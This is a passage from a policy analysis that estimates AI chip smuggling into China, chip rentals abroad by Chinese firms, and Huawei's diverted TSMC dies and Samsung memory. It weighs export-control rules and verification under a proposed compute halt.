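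Grunewald and Fist also modeled cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia that order servers in bulk and pass some of them on to China. They assumed between one and ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting at least 40% of them, but gave only a 20% chance that this route was in serious use in 2024. Later allegations about Company-1 and Megaspeed describe a very similar route. If even one of those allegations is true of 2024, they gave bulk orders too little weight in their estimate of 140,000. At the midpoints of their ranges, the cloud route would add around 65,000 chips. They think their method also errs toward overestimating, because they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and said less about how it could fail.

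Epoch AI kept the basic multiplication but changed several inputs. It used the same number of vendors for 2024 but a wider range, 20 to 200, for 2025, when journalists published fewer counts. It also raised the maximum sales per vendor for April to July 2025, when the US government had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips during that period.

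In another change, Epoch AI's model lets each of 75 vendors' sales vary while also exposing all of them to a common shock, such as a sudden shortage. If the model only drew a separate random figure for each vendor, good and bad years would mostly cancel out, making the total look far more certain than it is. Giving every vendor the same figure would make the total swing wildly.

Finally, Epoch AI scales up the total to account for buyers who don't use a dealer. It assumes dealers handle about 82% of the trade, with a range of 57% to 96%. This gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

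This side of the calculation relies on what sellers told reporters, and they may have exaggerated because they were advertising. It could also count some chips more than once. Most of the dealers in the press reports said they worked with several distributors, and if one dealer sells a server to another, who then sells it to a user, both can count it as a sale.

### Combining the two sides

Epoch AI had two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, and gave more weight to the lower one because indictments contain specific quantities. Yet the combined median is 660,000, closer to the higher one, because of how the model averages them. It repeatedly draws one random value from each distribution and averages the pair. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and one such value is enough to pull up a pair's average, so the median of these averages is higher than the average of the two medians.

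The same procedure narrows the range to between 290,000 and 1.6 million, since the two models rarely produce extreme values at the same time. The narrower range is justified only if the models' errors are unrelated, and the models share some evidence. Five traders appear in both, although they account for only about 3% of the allegations. The Financial Times' report that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of chips during the H20 ban may create a larger overlap. Supermicro's servers were prominent in that report, and prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of them went to China in the same spring.

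Epoch AI averages the two sides instead of adding them, so such an overlap does not directly inflate the total. But a mistake in the shared reporting could bias both sides in the same direction, so the true range is probably somewhat wider than the published one.

The three estimates also share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk uses Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from them. All three estimates rely on a few investigations by the same newspapers.

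Epoch AI says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000 H100e. Its combined estimate roughly supports this, but its export-side model alone leaves about a one-in-five chance that the total is lower. It would be lower if a large share of smuggling was detected and a few of the detected cases had failed or were false. Someone who distrusts the dealers' claims should probably not rule out a total in the 200,000s.

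### A check against customs data

Customs records provide evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors or dealers. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

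Smuggling through Malaysia might produce a gap like this, because smugglers have to deceive officials when the chips leave Malaysia but have less to hide when they arrive in China. At the prices Epoch AI uses for the Supermicro servers and for the Financial Times' dealers, $3.2 billion would buy between 140,000 and 180,000 H100e. That would be about a quarter of Epoch AI's total, all of it through Malaysia.

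The gap could also have innocent causes. Customs offices often disagree about a shipment that stops on the way, because one records where the goods were made and the other records where they went next. Some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips at all. Still, the size of the gap is hard to explain if the smuggling trade is very small. The gap is also about 240 times the value of the shipments that C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026) identified in trade data.

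### Smuggled chips as a share of computing power

Nvidia has called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description if smuggled chips are compared with the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3% of the world's total, or about as much as the American company xAI had at the end of 2025.

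The same chips matter far more to China, where Epoch AI estimates they provide roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The low end of its range is about a fifth. At the high end, smuggling would have supplied more computing power than legal imports and domestic production combined.

ChinaTalk estimates a lower share. It puts China's computing power at about 460,000 H100e from legal imports, 904,000 from domestic manufacturers, and 452,000 from smugglers. Smuggled chips would then provide a quarter of the computing power inside the country, nearly as much as legal imports. They make up only 16% of ChinaTalk's headline total of 2.8 million H100e, which also includes about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

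Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity and 6% of the inference capacity (used to run finished models) that China acquired in 2024 alone. That year China could still buy the H20, and Huawei had obtained a large supply of logic dies from TSMC. Grunewald and Fist's ranges, 1% to 40% for training and 1% to 30% for inference, are wide enough to be consistent with the later estimates.

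ChinaTalk tried to check its total of 2.8 million in a companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which works backwards from what Chinese AI services use. It estimates that serving users keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock, raises that figure to allow for idle time among the chips deployed for that work, and adds 128,000 for training, for a total of about 558,000. It then assumes that only 20% of China's whole stock is in operation at any moment, and dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million again.

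The match is less impressive because it depends on the article's assumption of 20%. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million. The calculation also appears to count some idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes deployed chips that are waiting for work. Dividing only the busy chips and the training cluster by 20% would give about 1.8 million, and smuggled chips would then make up a larger share of China's total than ChinaTalk's estimates imply.

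None of these shares is adjusted for chip quality. Chinese-made chips may run slower than advertised, and ChinaTalk thinks China needs its best chips, including smuggled Blackwells, for training. Smuggled chips could therefore make up a larger share of China's useful training capacity than of its total H100e. On the other hand, Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so large clusters of them may be harder to keep running. ChinaTalk also does not subtract burnt-out chips from its total.

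### Evidence since April 2026

None of the three estimates covers 2026. The closest thing to an update is *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* by Grunewald (2026), who helped make the 2024 estimate. He judged in November that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, but did not say how many chips smugglers had brought in that year.

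Nvidia now says that after visiting more warehouses it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, though it has not published a count. If that is right, a large part of Epoch AI's list of allegations no longer holds, and the older export-side median falls from 530,000 to about 380,000 H100e. There is some reason to doubt Nvidia's claim, because two of the eight data-centre operators it said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

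The other report would raise the total. Two people told The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China through Chinese companies. Epoch AI's entire list of allegations contains only about 157,000 chips. It is unclear how many of the 240,000 Megaspeed had bought, or whether some are already on the list under another name. If none are, the discounted base of 152,000 H100e would more than double. The estimated total would rise by a smaller proportion, because such a large discovery would also mean that investigators and journalists had found a bigger share of the trade than Epoch AI assumed.

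## Renting restricted chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without importing them by renting servers in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. It sends its code and data over the internet and downloads the trained model. The chips stay at the address on the paperwork, so nobody has to lie to the manufacturer or to customs. Smuggling totals leave these chips out. In its April 2026 estimate, Epoch AI counts only hardware that physically entered China, and it notes that US rules generally allowed rentals at the time.

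### Rentals with known chip numbers

The largest well-documented rental is in Malaysia. In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips there, or about 90,000 H100e (The Manila Times, *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). Aolani buys the servers from Aivres, which assembles them, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani was founded in late 2023, has a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia confirmed it had no objection to the new deal.

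Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case, spent about the same amount. In both cases, a Southeast Asian company ordered billions of dollars' worth of servers for Chinese customers. Aolani's servers are legal because they stay in Malaysia, but an export officer would have to visit the data centre to be sure they were still there.

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips owned by a company in Jakarta. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* notes that INF Tech was not on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

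Chinese companies also rent chips in Europe. ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through its Singaporean subsidiary Spring, which rented them from Nscale, a British company. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale did not mention ByteDance in its filings for an American stock listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer (Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). The Financial Times has since reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nscale has about $3 billion in leases with Chinese companies. One lease will let Tencent use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

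### Why renting was lawful

Export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology, and a chip rented remotely does not move. In 2009 BIS advised that a company providing computing capacity is not the exporter of what a customer creates with it, and in 2014 it added that using software on a remote server is not an export if the customer doesn't download it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that these opinions concerned particular facts and were never meant as a complete set of rules for cloud computing. But they left the rental business largely unrestricted when the chip controls began in 2022.

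Providers still had to screen customers against sanctions lists and follow the rules on forbidden end uses. Americans who helped with certain activities could need their own licence, and giving a customer remote access to controlled technology, rather than computing power, could count as an export, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

A Chinese company could rent chips inside the United States, since selling chips to an American data centre is not an export. Tan thinks that this probably happens, but that Chinese companies prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. BIS could have attached rental conditions to its export licences for chips going to data centres abroad, but it had not generally done so when Tan wrote in May 2026.

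The November 2026 rule takes roughly this approach, controlling the shipment of chips to a data centre rather than the rental itself. Its threshold is 758 H100e, or about 300 B200s, so every rental described above would exceed it. Morrison Foerster explain that data centres sharing work over a network count as one, so splitting a customer's work between sites doesn't necessarily keep an operator under the threshold. Existing operators that miss the February deadline for a licence will "face future export restrictions", so their main reason to comply may be to get more chips later. Morrison Foerster also say that BIS made contestable claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, so operators may still have to defend deals they had thought lawful.

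The rule leaves at least two loopholes. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see on a shopping site or social network. ByteDance runs a very large recommender system and also trains language models, so a data-centre operator would have to know which of the two ByteDance was using its chips for. The rule applies only to overseas data centres, which apparently leaves Chinese companies free to rent chips in the United States.

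### How much Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than twice its estimate for smuggling, and more than China has from any other single source. ChinaTalk assigned a range of sizes to each known or reported project, then multiplied the total to account for undiscovered projects. The biggest unknown is a cluster that ByteDance and the American company Oracle are developing in Johor, Malaysia.

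The rentals described above come to about 61,000 chips, or roughly 150,000 H100e, if Aolani completes its installation. This is 15% of ChinaTalk's central figure. The rest comes from projects of less certain size and an allowance for undiscovered ones.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The low end comes from press reports of Chinese rentals, some of which have yet to begin. To get the high end, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips that were not available for commercial rent, such as those reserved for leading American AI developers. The high end is the most that Chinese companies could rent if they outbid everyone else. King thinks the true number is probably near the low end.

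An extra 670,000 H100e would increase China's computing power by about 60%, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. This implies that China has about 1.1 million H100e of its own. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million inside China, including smuggled chips, which would make the increase 37%.

Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly already train their newest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays are a problem when a cluster combines chips in several countries, but they matter much less if all the chips are in one building in Malaysia. The chips then mostly exchange data with each other, and the developer in China only needs to send instructions and collect results. Chinese rules against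 sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as one reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested.

### Whether renting replaces smuggling

A developer who wants to train a model needs computing power and doesn't necessarily care who owns the chips. Smuggled servers can cost up to twice the normal price and come without Nvidia's support, while a rented cluster comes with staff to maintain it. Renting should therefore take customers away from smugglers, and a ban on renting should send some of those customers back. Tan similarly argues that if Washington restricted renting only from foreign data centres, Chinese companies would have a reason to try American ones.

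There is good evidence that companies switch to another route when one closes. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance steadily moved training to data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to TechSpot's account of a Financial Times report. But smugglers also did very good business during the ban. Renting and smuggling both seem to have replaced legal purchases, so we can't tell from this whether a company that can no longer rent will turn to a smuggler.

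The November rule is the first real test of that. Chinese companies had tried to reserve capacity abroad before the rules tightened, according to three unnamed people cited by Reuters (Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026)). Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that within a week of the rule taking effect, rental prices for Nvidia's B300 were falling and Asian data centres were looking for American customers. We would expect this if Chinese customers were leaving. To show that they had gone to smugglers, we would also need to see prices or sales rise on China's black market, and there is no direct evidence of either so far.

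A shift from renting chips to buying smuggled ones may be hard to detect even if it happens. Nvidia has told partners in Southeast Asia that it is temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Smugglers could therefore lose supply while gaining customers, and prices might rise while sales fall.

Some customers, such as ByteDance and Tencent, would be unlikely to switch to the black market because they have large businesses outside China that they could lose if prosecutors caught them smuggling. Many of the defence-linked institutions that C4ADS found in Chinese procurement records may never have been able to rent lawfully, so a rental ban would change little for them. If a tenth of the rented capacity that ChinaTalk estimates moved to the black market, it would add about 100,000 H100e of demand, around a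 fifth of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025.

Data centres could also become a source of smuggled chips. The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was training on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Decoder. An operator that has lost its Chinese tenants and still has loans to repay has more reason to sell its servers to a broker. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send restricted chips on to other countries.

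### Bills in Congress and the case for renting

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence for remote access itself, instead of working through chip shipments. The House of Representatives passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and the Senate's version went to the Banking Committee. The bill was still not law in mid-November, though Freshfields had suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, did not include it among the three chip bills on which he urged quick action that month, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). But the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, called Chinese remote access "unacceptable" at a hearing on 3 December (Hendrix, *Transcript of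 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Neither version would ban anything until BIS wrote the rules. The House text covers any foreign person and seems to include online software, which IAPS warn could give BIS power over access to American AI models as well as chips. The Senate text covers only China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and only renting basic infrastructure such as servers. IAPS consider the infrastructure limit too narrow, because a developer could train the same model on a platform managed by the provider. A weaker bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

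Some people would rather have Chinese companies rent chips than own them. A provider can, in principle, see what its customers are running, and American intelligence agencies have legal authority to collect information from US cloud companies about foreigners abroad. The US government can also cut off a renter, but it can't recover a chip that is already in China. Tan adds that the US can use the threat of a cutoff only once, because China would respond by speeding up its own chip industry, and that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths.

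In practice the monitoring barely exists. Cloud providers generally say they don't look at customers' work, and when ChinaTalk asked the four big American ones what share of their capacity served Chinese companies, none would answer. Aolani and Nscale are not American, so US surveillance law may not reach them in the same way. Cutting off a customer also doesn't take away a model it has already trained and downloaded. Renting is therefore safer than selling only if someone checks what the chips are being used for before the training is finished.

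### Rented chips under a halt

MIRI's draft agreement would require this kind of checking, because inspectors would monitor clusters in member states the same way, whoever was renting them. Non-parties could still rent these clusters, although the draft's commentary says member states could bar them if necessary.

BIS's threshold would be far too high for a halt. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 758 H100e could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about 15 days. BIS chose a threshold that would hinder China's largest developers, but a halt has to prevent even one forbidden training run by anyone.

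False identities would matter less under a global halt than they do now. BIS's rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and a contract with a company called Spring can hide that from the operator. Under a halt, an inspector who found a forbidden training run could stop it without knowing that ByteDance was behind it.

But a false name could still help a developer split up a training run. The draft requires no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP. A developer could train a model to just under that limit in one data centre, download it, and continue in another under a different name. About 100 such steps would reach 10^24 FLOP, and because the steps would run one after another, the data centres would not need fast links between them. Inspectors would miss this if they looked only at the size of each run. They would also have to check whether a run had started from an existing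 model, and compare customer records across countries where, as Tan notes, shell companies can hide who owns a customer.

Data centres in countries outside the agreement are a more serious gap. Member states would generally not sell AI chips to non-parties, but a non-party that had them anyway could rent them to developers anywhere, including in member states. Those developers would only have to hide their payments and internet traffic, not smuggle hardware. Member states could respond by pressuring the host country. BIS already threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion of its rental rule, and the threat would carry more weight if China joined in.

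## Diverted dies and memory in Huawei's AI chips

Smuggling and renting give Chinese companies access to Nvidia chips. The Chinese company Huawei designs its own AI chips, called Ascend, but has relied on foreign factories for many of the parts. It obtained nearly three million logic dies made by TSMC in Taiwan, apparently through another Chinese company, and millions of stacks of South Korean memory. Estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips exclude these parts, which may have added more to China's computing power than the smuggling did.

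### The parts of an AI chip

A factory can't make a single logic die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers often put two or more in one chip. A powerful chip also needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the packaging step, a company mounts the logic dies and the HBM on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires that connect them. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each and eight stacks of HBM. The older 910B has one logic die and half as much memory.

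The dies, memory and packaging can each come from a different company, so a company that makes one part may never see the finished chip. Anyone can look up whether an Nvidia H100 is restricted, but a foundry, a factory that makes dies to its customers' designs, has to work out whether each new design is. Once a customer has deceived it, the foundry may go on to make millions of dies for that customer, whereas a server smuggler usually has to explain each large order.

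### TSMC and the Sophgo orders

TSMC has said it stopped all shipments to Huawei in mid-September 2020, according to Taiwan News. In autumn 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. The die reportedly matched one TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese governments that a chip it had made might have reached a restricted company.

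Sophgo was a more convincing customer than Epoch AI's description of it as a shell company suggests. It has ties to Bitmain, a well-known maker of cryptocurrency mining machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Sophgo denied doing any direct business with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to try to clear its name. The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025.

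RAND researcher Lennart Heim estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's design, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the number that reached Huawei at more than 2.9 million. Huawei could use them long after TSMC had cut Sophgo off. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (October 2025).

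If the reports are right, Sophgo misled TSMC about where the dies were going, but TSMC had the design. Heim argued that because the dies were designed for AI, TSMC should not have supplied them to any company headquartered in China, even one without links to Huawei. TSMC says it has always complied with the rules and is cooperating with the authorities. It also warned in its annual report that there was "no assurance" that compliance problems would not be discovered, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

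The US Commerce Department investigated, and in April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. That would be very large for an export-control violation. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). The German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales to Huawei (Morales, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty*, 2026). Epoch AI values the TSMC wafers at roughly $500 million, so a $1 billion fine would be about twice the value of the sales. No penalty or settlement appears to have been made public by early December 2026, more than two years after the discovery.

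### New rules for foundries

BIS changed its rules much faster. Since January 2025, a foundry or packaging company exporting an advanced logic chip has had to presume that it is a restricted AI chip. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome the presumption. A designer approved or authorised under the rule could attest that the chip was below the performance limit. The foundry could package the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and verify the number of transistors. Or an approved packaging company could verify the number.

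These checks meant that a foundry no longer had to take an unknown customer's word for what a chip could do, but they did not stop Chinese companies from using TSMC. According to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process, the class of technology used for the diverted dies, until 19 November 2026. Their orders may have been legal.

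On that date BIS stopped letting the affected Chinese customers use the technical checks, so they now need a licence unless an exception applies. TSMC told staff to halt these customers' orders at 16 nanometres and below. It will generally offer them only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. The Straits Times adds that TSMC now looks into customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, even when an order comes through an intermediary in Europe or the United States.

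The new rule makes it harder to pass off a powerful chip as a weak one, but it makes the customer's nationality more important. A Chinese company that can't get a licence has a reason to order through a designer with no apparent connection to China. Patel and colleagues already believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get TSMC to make its network switches, and that TSMC was also making Huawei's data-centre processor. If so, Huawei could use more of China's own factory capacity for Ascend dies.

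### Memory from before and after the deadline

Huawei got most of its foreign memory by buying early. BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. China obtained about 13 million stacks in total, including those from other suppliers and routes. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western makers of AI chips. Officials and the press had been discussing the coming controls for months, so the buyers had plenty of warning.

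The controls on HBM weren't yet in force when Samsung sold these stacks, so this was mostly stockpiling rather than smuggling. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung's Chinese customers then passed the memory on to Huawei.

After the deadline, Samsung's HBM allegedly kept reaching China, attached to non-functional chips to disguise it. Patel and colleagues say that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied these chips, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory and reuse it. Because the companies' revenues returned to normal, Patel and colleagues think this route closed in 2025, after they had exposed it.

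Epoch AI is less sure that the trade ended, and includes smuggled HBM in its estimate for 2026. It treats unusually high revenue at the two distributors as smuggling income, then divides by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte to estimate how much memory was smuggled. By this method, memory smuggled in 2025 allowed Huawei to save enough of its stockpile for about 150,000 more 910Cs, and memory smuggled in 2026 would be enough for 80,000 newer 950DT chips. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. A distributor's revenue can rise for other reasons, and the method would miss any smuggler that kept its sales off the books.

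### From parts to H100-equivalents

We can compare these parts with smuggled Nvidia chips by working out how many 910Cs they would make. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C equals about 0.79 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that 20% of the memory is lost in packaging, and the table applies the same loss to the dies.

| Step | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Parts obtained | 2.9 million | 13 million |
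| Parts in each 910C | 2 | 8 |
| Complete sets | 1.45 million | 1.63 million |
| Chips after 20% packaging loss | 1.16 million | 1.3 million |
| H100e | 920,000 | 1.03 million |

The two results can't be added, because each chip needs both dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes that only 80% of the stockpiled memory went to Huawei, which would lower the memory figure to about 820,000 H100e and make memory the tighter limit. If all of it had gone to Huawei, the dies would run out first and limit the total to about 920,000 H100e.

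Either total is higher than Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, though well within that estimate's range. Not all of the parts became chips in those two years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from late 2024 to the end of 2025, or about 600,000 H100e if a 910B counts as half a 910C. Some of those chips had dies made in China, but nearly all of them seem to have used foreign memory.

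ChinaTalk's estimate of 904,000 H100e from Chinese manufacturers presumably includes many Ascends with TSMC dies and Samsung memory. If so, the share of China's computing power that depends on evading or anticipating export controls is considerably larger than the smuggling estimates suggest.

The parts were also cheap. At $500 million for 2.9 million dies, each die cost about $170. Eight 16-gigabyte stacks would cost about $1,900 at Epoch AI's assumed price. Allowing for packaging losses, the parts cost around $3,600 per H100e, compared with about $18,000 for the Supermicro servers sold to Company-1. But the servers came ready to use, while Huawei still had to pay for packaging and everything around the chip.

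An H100e of Ascends is probably less useful in practice than an H100e of Nvidia chips, because Huawei's software is much less mature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Smuggled Nvidia chips may therefore have contributed more to training, even if the diverted parts added more nominal capacity.

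### Chinese production in 2026

Whether diversion still matters depends on how quickly Chinese factories can replace the foreign parts. They have made more progress with logic dies than with memory. SMIC, China's leading foundry, now makes 7-nanometre dies in volume, and Patel and colleagues forecast that it would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. They thought that millions of Ascend dies would require at most 20,000 of those wafers.

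SMIC's dies are worse than TSMC's. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect. That is probably why Huawei's new Ascend 950 has two dies of only about 400 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI. The 950 performs about half as well as an H100.

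Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. It divides them by source of memory, and the chips' rated speeds give the H100e for each group:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
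| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Foreign HBM therefore supports about 43% of Huawei's output this year, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out before the year ends. The 950PR avoids the shortage by using slower memory. Huawei designed it for processing users' prompts, because this needs less memory bandwidth than generating answers.

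Forecasts of Chinese HBM production in 2026 vary widely. The main producer is CXMT, and a smaller company, XMC, is also starting up. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would need only about a million stacks, at four per chip, although other Chinese chip designers would also get some of CXMT's output. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* predicted much more, enough Chinese HBM for about 600,000 chips as powerful as an H100, with eight stacks in each.

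If Epoch AI is right, smuggled memory will matter most over the next few years. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times that much HBM would raise the total to about 11 million, but the memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. By 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e without any smuggling.

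### Watching factories under a halt

TSMC failed to recognise that Sophgo's dies would end up with Huawei. Under the halt in MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors tracking chip parts would instead need to recognise that the dies were for AI chips and follow them to a declared facility, whoever had ordered them. If 2.9 million dies left a factory and no matching chips appeared in the register, the gap would be obvious even if the customer's name was false.

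The Sophgo case offers some support for this plan. Once TechInsights had found the die, TSMC could stop the supply by cutting off one customer, and Huawei had no other foundry that could immediately replace TSMC at the same scale. Counting is also much easier when all the goods come from one company. Analysts agree fairly closely on how many dies were involved, while the high end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled Nvidia chips is more than five times the low end.

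But TSMC had already made nearly three million dies by the time an outside laboratory opened a Huawei processor and found the evidence. Someone building a secret cluster would not sell the chips, so a laboratory might have none to examine. Inspectors would have to catch the diversion during production at the foundry, which would be earning money from the order and might prefer not to ask questions.

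A smuggler who couldn't use a false customer could still lie about what a die was for. Inspectors could often detect the lie from the die's size, since a 910C die is almost five times as large as the processor in one of Huawei's phones. But they couldn't rely on a simple test such as whether a chip has HBM, because the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's expected output in 2026, apparently has none. The alleged CoAsia and Faraday shipments suggest that smugglers could also use worthless chips to carry valuable memory. Inspectors would have to test finished products as well as count them.

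MIRI's plan looks most vulnerable before it takes effect. Buyers got 7 million stacks of HBM from Samsung with only a month's formal notice, and governments would probably negotiate a halt in public for much longer than that. Inspectors who began by counting new parts at the factory would miss anything bought during the negotiations, so states would have to declare their stocks of loose dies and memory along with their working chips. Those stocks would be harder to find than a data centre, because parts in storage use no electricity.

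## Whether legal sales of weaker chips reduce smuggling

Chinese developers who can legally buy chips nearly as good as smuggled ones should be willing to pay less for smuggled chips, or not buy them at all. If so, the United States could shrink the black market by letting Nvidia sell near-threshold chips, whose performance is set just under a legal limit. Four events could have tested this idea: the H20's introduction in 2024, its restriction in April 2025, its return that July, and the approval of H200 sales in December 2025. None was a clean test, because the H20 was probably too weak to compete with smuggled chips for training, and the H200, which is good enough, arrived late and in small numbers.

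### When a legal chip competes with a smuggled one

A legal chip limits what a sensible buyer will pay a smuggler. The limit is roughly:

*price of the legal chip × (work the smuggled chip does ÷ work the legal chip does) − cost of extra risk and missing support*

If a legal chip costs $30,000 and a smuggled one does twice the work, the buyer should pay at most $60,000 for the smuggled one, minus a discount for the risk of penalties and the lack of service from Nvidia. The legal chip hurts the smuggler only if this limit is below the price the smuggler already charged.

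The legal chip also has to be available in large enough numbers. A company that needs 30,000 chips and can lawfully buy only 10,000 may still buy the other 20,000 from smugglers.

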